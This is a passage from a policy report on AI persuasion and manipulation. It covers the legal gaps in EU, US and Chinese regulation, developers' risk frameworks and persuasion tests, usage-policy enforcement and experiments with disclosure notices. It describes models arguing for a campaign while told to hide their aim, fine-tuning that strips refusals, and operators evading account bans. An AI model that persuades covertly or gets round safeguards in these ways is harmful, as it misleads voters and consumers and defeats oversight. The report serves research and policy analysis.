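If true claims are easier to argue for, competition could favour the side with the better case, however many messages each side sends. This is somewhat plausible, because a side whose claims are true has more evidence to cite and less to fear from fact-checkers.

In the contest model, a large enough cost advantage can outweigh a better case. Suppose that a better case makes each message 50% more effective. With equal costs, the side with the better case wins 60% of the time. If only its opponent has the tool that halves costs, the opponent sends twice as many messages, and the better side's chance falls to 1.5 / (1.5 + 2), or 43%. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility when they warn that access to the most capable AI could beat a stronger case.

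Their own data cast doubt on any such advantage for truth, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If that holds generally, the side willing to invent claims may even do better, because it has more claims to choose from. The finding is only a correlation, though, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to hear true or false versions of the same claim. Many political disputes are also about values, where neither side's position is true or false in any simple sense.

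The experiments also left out rebuttal by an opponent, the main way that truth might win, because participants heard from one persuader at a time. A false statistic that works in a private chat might fail in a debate where the other side can give the real one, and a party that gets caught may lose credibility for the rest of the campaign. This protection is weak when the persuader is a disposable account with no reputation to lose. It is also weak when campaigns talk to voters separately, because a voter who chats with only one side's bot won't hear the other side's answer unless she looks for it.

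## Why the law has difficulty regulating persuasion

The fifth premise in the case for concern is that law and safeguards will not contain automated persuasion. Law can fail because of a gap in the rules, where a harmful practice is legal, or a gap in enforcement, where the practice is illegal but nobody discovers it or acts on it. A new statute can close a gap in the rules but may do nothing about enforcement. Regulation of persuasion is prone to both gaps, for six main reasons.

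### Six obstacles

#### No agreed definition

People need to know in advance what a law forbids, especially when the fines are large, but lawmakers have no agreed definition of manipulation to use. The European Union's AI Act bans some "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" without defining the phrase. The February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* allow a companion bot to be human-like and engaging, but not if its manipulation is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, such as unhealthy dependency. A developer whose bot pleads with users not to leave may not find out whether it is merely engaging or harmfully manipulative until many people have used it.

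Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by banning particular acts. They don't need a theory of manipulation to prohibit a chatbot from claiming to be a doctor, or to require it to stop when a user asks to end the conversation. But developers can find tricks that aren't on the list of banned acts. EU consumer law therefore combines a list of banned sales practices with a general ban on unfair ones, which courts can apply to practices that aren't on the list.

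#### Conversations that leave no public record

A party's opponents and the press can hear a false claim on television, but they can't see what a chatbot texts a voter. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a partner at the texting firm Vector Political says some people talk to its bot for hours. A voter whom a chatbot misleads probably won't complain, because she doesn't know that it misled her, and she can't tell whether it promised her neighbour the opposite.

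Private conversations with campaign chatbots leave records, even if the public can't see them. According to CBS News, campaigns can receive full transcripts. A law could require campaigns to keep these transcripts and let a regulator read a random sample. If a bot invented a quotation in 1% of its conversations, a sample of 500 would have a 99% chance of including at least one example. Voters would lose some privacy, since they may have told the bot about their health or religion, and removing their names would only partly protect them.

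#### Lawful and harmful uses that look alike

The same technique can be banned in one product but not in another. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission considers it unlikely to cause significant harm, so the ban doesn't apply. A chatbot that used the same techniques to sell ruinous investments could well be illegal. An inspector therefore couldn't tell which chatbot was illegal by examining only their techniques.

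A good way around this is to regulate the persuader's role instead of the technique. EU law already requires people who sell insurance to act honestly, fairly and professionally in the customer's best interests. If a similar duty applied to an AI assistant that earns commission on dishwashers, a regulator could ask whether it recommended a suitable one, without classifying its sentences. This works less well in politics, because nobody expects a campaign to put each voter's interests first, and few people would want a regulator to decide what those interests are.

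#### Free-speech protection

A general American ban on one-sided or false political claims by chatbots would almost certainly fail in court because of the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court ruled that Ohio had violated the amendment by fining Margaret McIntyre $100 for leaving her name off some leaflets she handed out in 1988 opposing a school tax. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the court struck down a law against lying about military medals.

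Narrower rules are more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court let Illinois sue fundraisers for fraud because they had kept 85% of donations and allegedly misled donors about how much of each gift went to charity. The same reasoning should apply to fraud committed through a chatbot. In *Citizens United* (2010), the court also upheld rules requiring political advertisers to disclose who paid for their ads.

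It is unclear whether a chatbot's own words count as speech under the First Amendment. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that the output of the companion app Character.AI was speech. A campaign has a stronger claim to protection because it decides what its bot argues for. European governments have more freedom to regulate. In 2013, for example, the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio.

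#### Downloadable models and foreign operators

ChatGPT's refusal apparently didn't stop the Chinese operation against Sanae Takaichi, and a law that binds only AI companies wouldn't have stopped it either, because its operators also used downloadable models. The AI Act covers deployers (the organisations that use an AI system) as well as providers, including those outside the EU if people use the output inside it. But an anonymous group in another country is unlikely to pay a European fine. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which might cover some covert persuasion by governments.

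Authorities and companies can still act against the parts of an operation within their reach. Phone companies can block senders, social networks can remove accounts, and advertising firms can refuse payments. The radio stations and news sites that carried some operations' material are easier to find than the person typing the prompts. US law already bars foreigners from spending money on American elections, so the gap with foreign operators is mostly in enforcement.

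#### Harm spread thinly over many people

Suppose a shopping assistant advises a million people and steers 14% of them to a dishwasher that leaves them €20 worse off. The 14% comes from the bookshop experiment, and the €20 is invented. Together, these 140,000 people lose €2.8 million, but none of them will hire a lawyer to recover €20.

In commerce, a regulator or a collective lawsuit can add up many small losses, so the small size of each loss is a manageable obstacle. The harm from changed votes can't be added up in this way. If a chatbot misleads 2,000 people into changing their votes, those people may have lost no money, and the people with the strongest complaint are those who voted the other way. The AI Act's ban on manipulation faces this difficulty.

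### What Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, and Article 5(1)(b) bans certain systems that exploit vulnerable people. Both have applied since 2 February 2025. Offenders can face fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Partly because the fines are so large, the European Commission says authorities should read the bans narrowly. Its guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could read the bans more broadly.

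In an invented case, a European city holds a referendum on closing its centre to private cars. The campaign for closure runs a chatbot on its website. The chatbot openly says that it is an AI that supports closure, and the campaign has told it to give as many facts as possible. In a typical conversation it makes 40 claims, all in favour of closure, and 10 of them are false. The campaign knows this from its own tests but hasn't fixed it. About 20,000 residents use the chatbot.

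To apply Article 5(1)(a), an authority must establish four things and a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

**Someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it.** This is easy to show, because the campaign uses the system for its own organised purposes, which makes it a deployer. It would still be a deployer if it were based in Switzerland, because residents of an EU city read the output. The company that made the underlying model has separate responsibilities, which depend on what it could control.

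**The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.** The residents can read everything the bot writes, so nothing is subliminal in the ordinary sense. However, the European Commission lists "misdirection" as a subliminal technique, meaning that a system draws attention to some content to keep people from noticing other content. An authority could try to apply that to a one-sided selection of facts, but most advertising would then count as subliminal too.

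The ten false claims are a better basis for the case, and this part of it probably succeeds. The Commission defines deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing them in a way that undermines their autonomy. Nobody has to intend the deception, since a system can learn it in training. The guidelines make an exception for language models that make things up by accident, but only if the system has proper warnings and safeguards against errors and is not deployed in sensitive contexts, such as elections. A campaign that knew about the errors and left them in place would have trouble relying on this exception.

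The 30 true claims are harder to challenge. The Commission cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that even accurate information can mislead consumers if a seller presents it in a way that distorts their decision. But the Commission also describes lawful persuasion as giving people relevant and accurate information and helping them evaluate it. A selection of true claims could fit either description.

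**The technique must materially distort people's behaviour.** This means it must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Commission interprets appreciable impairment as a substantial reduction in that ability, and explicitly includes effects on opinions and beliefs. The authority must show that the technique is likely to have this effect on an average member of the group it targets. It doesn't have to find a resident who changed her vote or prove that any particular percentage of people would change their minds.

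The experiments support the authority's case, because participants changed their opinions and rarely noticed false claims. But accurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as false ones, so the campaign could argue that its true claims persuaded residents, who would have made the same decision without the ten false ones. The authority could test this by randomly assigning volunteers to the campaign's bot or to a version with the false claims removed. If the two had the same effect, the authority's case would be much weaker. It is uncertain whether this condition would be met.

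**The behaviour must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.** The case probably fails this test. The main types of harm in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic. The Commission adds that effects on individuals should be "material and significant in each case". A resident who votes for a car-free centre because of an invented statistic about air quality hasn't obviously suffered any of these harms.

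The authority could reply that the guidelines also mention broader social harms, and that the number of people affected counts when judging how serious a harm is. It could also point out that the Act names democracy among the things it protects. But the Commission treats social harm as something that can compound harm to individuals, and it gives no example in which damage to a vote is enough by itself.

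The other reply is that the Act also covers harm to "another person or group of persons", and some shopkeepers may lose a large part of their income if closure passes. To use this argument, the authority would have to show that the bot was likely to change the result of the referendum. It would then have to persuade a court to treat the consequences of a democratic vote as harm from a chatbot, which few judges would want to do.

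Small changes to the case can change the answer.

| Version of the bot | Prohibited technique | Material distortion | Significant harm | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes only true, one-sided claims | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unlikely | Not banned |
| Makes 10 false claims in 40 | Yes | Arguable | Probably not | Probably not banned |
| Tells opponents the wrong voting date | Yes | Yes | Arguable, since they lose a vote but no money | Uncertain |
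| Invents a crisis to get residents to donate their savings | Yes | Yes | Yes, financial | Banned |

In the third version, the authority might not need the AI Act, because ordinary election law often covers false information about how or when to vote.

#### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion and significant harm, but the authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that people in these groups may already be less able to make such a decision.

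If the referendum bot singled out older residents with reduced cognitive capacity and frightened them about traffic, this provision would make the second and third conditions easier to meet. It wouldn't solve the problem with harm, because a vote against cars harms an 80-year-old no more than it harms anyone else. The provision is much more useful against a bot that sells the same residents insurance they don't need.

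The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, Article 5(1)(b), leaves out some people who seem vulnerable. It covers people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a "specific social or economic situation". The Commission counts extreme poverty, debt and temporary unemployment as such situations, but not loneliness or grievances, because anyone may experience them. The maker of a companion bot that plays on an adult's loneliness could therefore breach Article 5 only under 5(1)(a), which bans manipulative and deceptive techniques.

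Nobody knows how courts will apply these rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that about a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them. Enforcement is split among many national bodies, with several in some countries. The rules therefore leave a gap for political persuasion, where harm is hard to show, and enforcement may be lacking in the clearer financial cases.

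### The EU's disclosure rules

Article 50 of the AI Act is less strict than the prohibitions in Article 5, but it applies to far more systems. The company that provides a chatbot must design it to inform people that they are dealing with an AI. Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* explains that there is an exception where this is obvious from the circumstances. Providers must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that they publish without human review or editorial control.

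These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines explaining the duties apply only after formal adoption in every EU language, but companies must comply with Article 50 in the meantime.

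The referendum bot satisfies Article 50(1) by announcing that it is an AI, and it would still comply if it didn't mention that it works for the campaign. The article does not require the bot to disclose who pays for it, what it is trying to achieve or what it has left out. A sponsored shopping assistant could also comply while pushing the machine with the highest commission, although consumer law might then apply. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) argues that current rules emphasise what a system is, and that regulation should also address what it is trying to do. In the paper's experiment, a notice saying only that the chatbot was an AI made practically no difference to persuasion.

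#### Whether political advertising law covers chatbots

Another EU law, Regulation (EU) 2024/900, does require political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. It has applied in full since October 2025. Online advertisers may use personal data to target voters only if they collected it from those voters and have their explicit consent. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as religion or health.

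This regulation has no rules written for AI chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's claim that it does not govern them seems too strong. It defines political advertising as preparing or spreading a message "by any means", normally for payment, through in-house activities or as part of an advertising campaign. The message must come from or on behalf of a political actor, or be likely and designed to influence a vote or a legislative process. A chatbot that a party pays for and instructs to win votes appears to fit that definition.

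The regulation is still difficult to apply in practice because it was written for identifiable advertisements, and a chatbot composes a different message for each person. A regulator would have to decide whether the advertisement is the bot, each conversation or each reply. A label at the start of the conversation, with a link to details about the sponsor, would be a sensible solution, but no court has confirmed that it would be enough.

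A general assistant that answers a question about the referendum fits the definition less well, because no political actor has asked it to argue for anything. If its provider secretly favoured one side, an authority could argue that the provider had designed the answers to influence the vote. The authority would have to prove this, probably from internal instructions or training records. The main problem with campaign bots may therefore be legal uncertainty, while the main problem with secretly biased assistants is detecting the bias.

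### The United States

American law has no equivalent of Article 5. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury et al., 2026) examined 684 enacted and proposed federal documents about AI. Most documents that mentioned a given risk gave it no more than a few sentences. But the study leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, and those laws matter most here.

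The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices in commerce. A company could break it by promising neutral advice while its assistant secretly favoured sponsors. The Act doesn't cover ordinary political campaigning, so it can prohibit a chatbot's false claims about a dishwasher but not its false claims about a candidate.

#### Calls and texts

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts the use of automatic dialling systems or artificial voices to call mobile phones without the person's consent. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial. It later fined the consultant behind the call $6 million, though a jury acquitted him of criminal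 charges in 2025.

The same law restricts text conversations much less. KPBS's *The new robocall* (2024) explains that campaigns use platforms where a person technically starts each message, but the process is automated in practice. The Supreme Court made texting easier in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), when it ruled that a system counts as an automatic dialling system only if it uses a random or sequential number generator, which campaigns that text people from a voter list usually don't use.

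Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told KERA News that when campaigns use AI to text voters, a human writes and sends the first message in almost all cases, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. This generally lets a campaign have an AI text with a voter for an hour without her consent, though it would need consent for an AI to speak to her on her mobile for 30 seconds. Better enforcement wouldn't close this gap, because the law doesn't deal with long conversations. That is understandable, since Congress was trying to stop unwanted calls when it passed the law in 1991.

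#### State laws on deepfakes and chatbots

According to Connecticut Public, about 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertisements, and not all of them require disclaimers. These laws are mostly about fake pictures, video or audio of real people, which a chatbot that argues in text under its own name doesn't create.

Even laws against deepfakes can run into the First Amendment. In 2024 California banned certain deceptive election material, and a man who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down the following year. The judge objected that the state had restricted too much speech, including satire, when candidates could respond with their own speech. Candidates can respond to a public video this way, but not to private text messages they have never seen.

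CBS News reports that most states don't require campaigns to tell voters they are texting with an AI. The best-known state laws are consistent with this, but confirming it would take a survey of all 50 states. California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, comes closest to requiring disclosure. It bans using a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote or a sale. But the law applies to public-facing websites and apps, so it may well not cover ordinary text messages. A prosecutor must also show that the bot's user intended to mislead people about what it was and knowingly deceived them about the content of the message.

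Utah and Maine have disclosure rules for chatbots in commerce. New York requires AI companions to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human, and California has a law on companion chatbots with extra protection for children. None of these laws sets a general rule for campaigns, so the report is probably right.

A state could probably require campaigns to disclose when they use AI to text voters without violating the First Amendment, since courts have upheld disclosure rules for political advertising. *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), which struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature, makes this less certain. A rule requiring a short notice from paid campaigns would be easier to defend than one that also applied to a resident acting alone who uses a chatbot to help write her messages.

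#### Federal moves against state laws

In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told other agencies to identify burdensome state laws and consider withholding some federal funds from the states that have them, and it asked for proposals for a national law that would override conflicting state rules.

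An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's bot law remains valid unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. But the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may discourage states from passing new laws, and there is no federal rule on AI texting to take their place. If Congress overrode the states without adding its own disclosure rule, this gap would grow.

### China's rules on human-like AI

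China regulates emotional manipulation by chatbots more directly than the EU or the United States. Its rules on AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 barred providers from manipulating users emotionally, setting "emotional traps" that lead them into unreasonable decisions, or making psychological control or addiction a design goal. It also required providers to tell users that they were talking to an AI, remind them to take a break after two hours, and let them leave without obstruction.

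The last of these requirements deals with the clinging companion in one sentence, without a test for significant harm. It shows that a specific rule can avoid the problem of definition. But phrases such as "unreasonable decisions" are as vague as anything in the AI Act, and vagueness is riskier where courts offer little protection against the government.

The rules also don't cover chatbots that persuade with plain facts and no simulated personality, which is how the most persuasive systems in the experiments worked. But other Chinese laws restrict political content that the authorities dislike, so an independent campaign bot would have little chance of operating legally. Rules that a state enforces against companies at home don't restrain its own influence operations abroad.

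### Which uses the laws miss

The table lists the main laws and whether the weakness of each is in its rules or its enforcement. The China entry describes the December 2025 draft.

| Law | What it requires | Uses it misses | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm | Political persuasion with no significant harm to individuals | Rules for politics, enforcement for fraud |
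| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | No harmful exploitation of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Exploitation of loneliness or grievances | Rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Chatbots must inform people that they are AI | Hidden sponsors, aims and omissions | Rules |
| EU political advertising regulation | Labels, named sponsors, limits on targeting | Probably neutral-looking assistants with a hidden bias | Unclear rules for chatbots, enforcement for hidden bias |
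| EU consumer law | No unfair or misleading sales practices | Politics and other non-commercial persuasion | Enforcement within commerce |
| US Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Consent for AI-voiced or automatically dialled calls to mobiles | Most AI text conversations that a person starts | Rules |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | No deceptive or unfair practices in commerce | Ordinary political campaigning | Rules for politics, enforcement for hidden sponsorship |
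| US state deepfake laws | Limits or disclaimers for some fake campaign media | Persuasion by text | Rules |
| California bot disclosure law | No deceptive use of undisclosed bots online to influence votes or sales | Probably text messages, and cases without provable intent | Both |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Disclosure, reminders, easy exit, no emotional manipulation | Factual persuasion without an imitation personality, and state operations abroad | Rules |

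## Whether company safeguards and warnings to users work

Where the law has gaps, AI companies could limit automated persuasion through their own rules, and users could learn to resist it. The fifth premise in the case for concern is true only if these protections fail too.

### Persuasion in the companies' risk frameworks

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that list the abilities they consider dangerous enough to test for before releasing a model. An early version of OpenAI's framework tracked four risks (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy) and graded each from "low" to "critical". According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion by April 2025, when the company dropped the category.

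OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, possible only with advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't meet the criteria but doesn't say which ones it fails.

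Severity is the most obvious criterion that persuasion might not meet, since a chatbot that swung a national election would not directly kill anyone. It is less clear that the harm could be remedied. Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within months, which supports OpenAI's decision, but an election result stands even if voters' opinions later drift back.

OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as a technical standard and state laws on content provenance (records of where a picture or text came from). Provenance records can help expose a fake photograph, but they do little about a persuasive chatbot that discloses it is an AI.

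By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025, a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and severe harm could reasonably result. Before a general release, the company would have to add safeguards and make a documented case that the remaining risk was acceptable. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It also doesn't recommend its strictest security against theft of such a model, because it expects the harm to develop fairly slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

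Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last updated in July, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research, but not for persuasion. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, so its position could change. But the reasons reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* concern hacking and control of its models, so there is no particular reason to expect persuasion to return to the framework.

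### What the EU code of practice requires

Because of regulation, the companies' documents cover persuasion again. The AI Act places special duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply with them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under its safety chapter, signatories must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model.

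The code addresses models that could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Signatories must work out how this could happen, test their models, define measurable levels of risk, reduce any risk they consider unacceptable and report to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused.

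OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet this code and a Californian law, lists harmful manipulation as a risk category. It defines three levels of risk, with examples, for each of the other categories, but none for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This seems hard to reconcile with the code's requirement for measurable levels. Anthropic says its own compliance framework covers harmful manipulation and has a tiered system for evaluating models.

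OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense for influence operations, because an article praising a politician may be harmless or may be posted by a network of fake accounts, and only the way it is used shows which. But monitoring doesn't measure how persuasive a model is. Post-training alone can change a model's persuasiveness by several points, so a routine update could make a popular assistant noticeably more persuasive without its developer knowing.

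### How developers test for persuasion

The quickest way to test persuasiveness is to ask people how convincing a text seems. To test its o1 model, OpenAI used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, and had raters compare the model's replies with human ones. Such ratings measure persuasion poorly, because a rater may admire an argument for a view she already holds, or recognise a good argument without changing her mind.

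A developer can also replace the human listener with another AI model. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money out of another. A computer can run thousands of these conversations overnight, but the score depends on how gullible the second model is, and that model has no real money to lose. Simulated listeners are more credible when fitted to human behaviour, like the model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to predict changes of opinion. Even a good predictor of opinions could fail to identify a model that excels at getting people to act, because effects on opinions and on actions were barely correlated in the petition experiments.

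Trials with real participants are the best of the three methods. Google DeepMind told Axios that its new tests included such trials (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes a design that measures people's attitudes, randomly assigns them to explicit steering by an AI, non-explicit steering or a comparison without AI, and then measures their attitudes and behaviour. It separates efficacy (how well manipulation works) from propensity (how readily a model tries it). Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also assesses persuasion and manipulation, as one of five risks.

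Cost isn't a good reason to avoid such trials. At the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid on Prolific, 5,000 conversations would cost about $12,000. Split between two models, they would be enough to measure the difference in persuasiveness to within about 2 points.

Interpreting the result is much harder. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to severe harm, but a trial measures something like a 13-point shift on a question about housing, and there is no accepted way to infer the risk of severe harm from such a shift. Researchers can't ethically test for severe harm directly, for example by letting a chatbot persuade people to give away their savings. A 15-minute trial also can't show how much a companion chatbot might influence someone over a year.

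Tests of a standard model may also miss what it could do after a customer fine-tunes it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company in Fortune (2025) for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. In the British experiments, training of this kind raised persuasiveness by up to 51%.

### Usage policies and their enforcement

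OpenAI now deals with persuasion mostly through rules on use. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

Anthropic and Google allow more political uses than OpenAI does. Anthropic used to ban campaign and lobbying content in general, but since September 2025 its policy has focused on political uses that are deceptive or disruptive, or that target particular voters. Google's generative AI policy prohibits deliberately misleading claims about democratic processes but does not ban campaigning in general. A candidate who used a chatbot on her website to explain her tax plan honestly would probably break OpenAI's rules, but might well comply with Google's and Anthropic's.

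The best evidence of enforcement is the dozens of networks that OpenAI and Anthropic have shut down. Most of the political ones were covert operations, so they are weak evidence of whether either company would stop an ordinary campaign that openly texts voters. Bans can also be easy to get around, as the Bangladeshi operator with 29 Claude accounts showed. Nobody knows how many operations went unnoticed, so we can't use the number of bans to estimate what share the companies catch.

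The models often don't enforce the policies. In the disclosure experiment below, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra argued for political positions under instructions to hide that it was trying to persuade anyone. Participants read that the conversation came from a campaign. The experiment was academic research rather than campaigning, but a model told to argue for lower rents can't reliably tell whether the instruction came from a researcher, a party official or a student preparing for a debate.

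Better training might help. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which now includes human agency among its five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the spec calls for models to help users make their own decisions, but OpenAI concedes that current models don't yet fully reflect the spec.

#### Models that anyone can download

Company safeguards do little to stop someone who runs a downloaded model. The licence may forbid deceptive campaigning, but the developer can't read the conversations and has no account to close. Anyone with the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also train it to stop refusing requests. Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing weights may allow people to remove a model's safeguards. A developer could sue a company for breaking its licence, but only if it found out about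 the breach.

This would matter less if downloadable models were poor persuaders, but with the right training even a small one can match a frontier model.

Downloadable models could also weaken the rules for other models. When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptable, it considers what similar models already offer and how well their developers protect them. If a persuasive model is already free to download, a new one adds little risk by this test. That is reasonable for any single release, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone.

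### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

If companies can't prevent persuasion, a notice might help users resist it. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to tell people that they are AI, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether this helps people resist persuasion. In July 2026 they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues, chosen because chatbots had persuaded people on them before. Everyone used the same chatbot, but participants saw different notices.

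Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw the label and also the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal.

Of the people who saw the AI label, 97.8% remembered it, but they already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had talked to one. A label might be more useful on a post in a social media feed, where readers have fewer clues about who wrote it.

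The statement of intent did give people new information. Those who saw it reported arguing back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were no angrier. This fits an older theory that people resist persuasion when they recognise it. The experiment doesn't prove that arguing back caused the smaller change in opinion, because participants reported these reactions after giving their final opinion. Some may also have changed their minds but been reluctant to admit it, because they had just read that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

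No group chatted about a neutral topic, so a small part of each rise could be ordinary drift between two answers to the same question. The gap of almost 7 points between the groups is more reliable, because drift should affect them equally. Participants also had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot, whereas in a real campaign many people might read the notice and close the window.

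### A general warning about AI persuasion

A campaign has little reason to display such a notice voluntarily, because participants who saw the instructions thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A covert operation would lie. An assistant's provider or a school could instead give a more general warning, which doesn't depend on the persuader's honesty.

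Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a one-paragraph warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. It explained that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then talked to GPT-4.1 about housing or to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, and the model usually argued against their initial view.

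Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). That was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, partly because the housing conversations had a fairly small effect to begin with. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the model would take, but this made no detectable difference. In that experiment alone, the general warning's effect fell just short of statistical significance. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

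Trust in AI in general fell by less than a point, which was not significant. That is encouraging, because a warning that made people distrust everything a chatbot told them could do more harm than good. But neither experiment tested whether warned participants became more discerning, rejecting more false claims than true ones. The warning may simply have made them harder to persuade, even with good arguments.

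We also don't know how long the protection lasts. Participants read the warning immediately before the conversation, and people who saw it above every chat might soon ignore it. Nobody has published a test of whether a lesson still protects voters months later.

### Why "Sponsored" labels did less

In the bookshop experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels had no statistically significant effect on how many people chose a sponsored book. The table compares that result with those of the two political studies. The reduction shown for the bookshop is the share of the gap between active persuasion and chat placement that disappeared.

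| Study | What the notice told people | Reduction in the effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This is an AI | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This is an AI, and here are its instructions to persuade you | About 54% |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI models can be told to persuade and may be one-sided | About 46% |
| Salvi and colleagues | These books are sponsored | About 17%, not significant |

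Chance could account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Labels removed about 35% of the effect at the upper end of the bookshop's margin of error, and the statement of intent removed about the same share at the lower end of its margin.

One possible explanation is that the labels were in the wrong place. The best predictors of a sale were the model's caveats and warnings about the other books, and a label on the sponsored book gives shoppers no reason to distrust those comments. The political notices, by contrast, cast doubt on the whole conversation.

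For a warning to work, people may also need an existing opinion to return to. Someone who learns that a chatbot is pushing a housing policy can go back to her earlier view, but a shopper choosing between unfamiliar novels doesn't have one. The shopper may also not mind that a book is sponsored if it sounds good.

A third possible explanation is familiarity, because people see the word "Sponsored" every day and have had years to learn to ignore it. If this is right, statements of intent would also become less effective as they became common.

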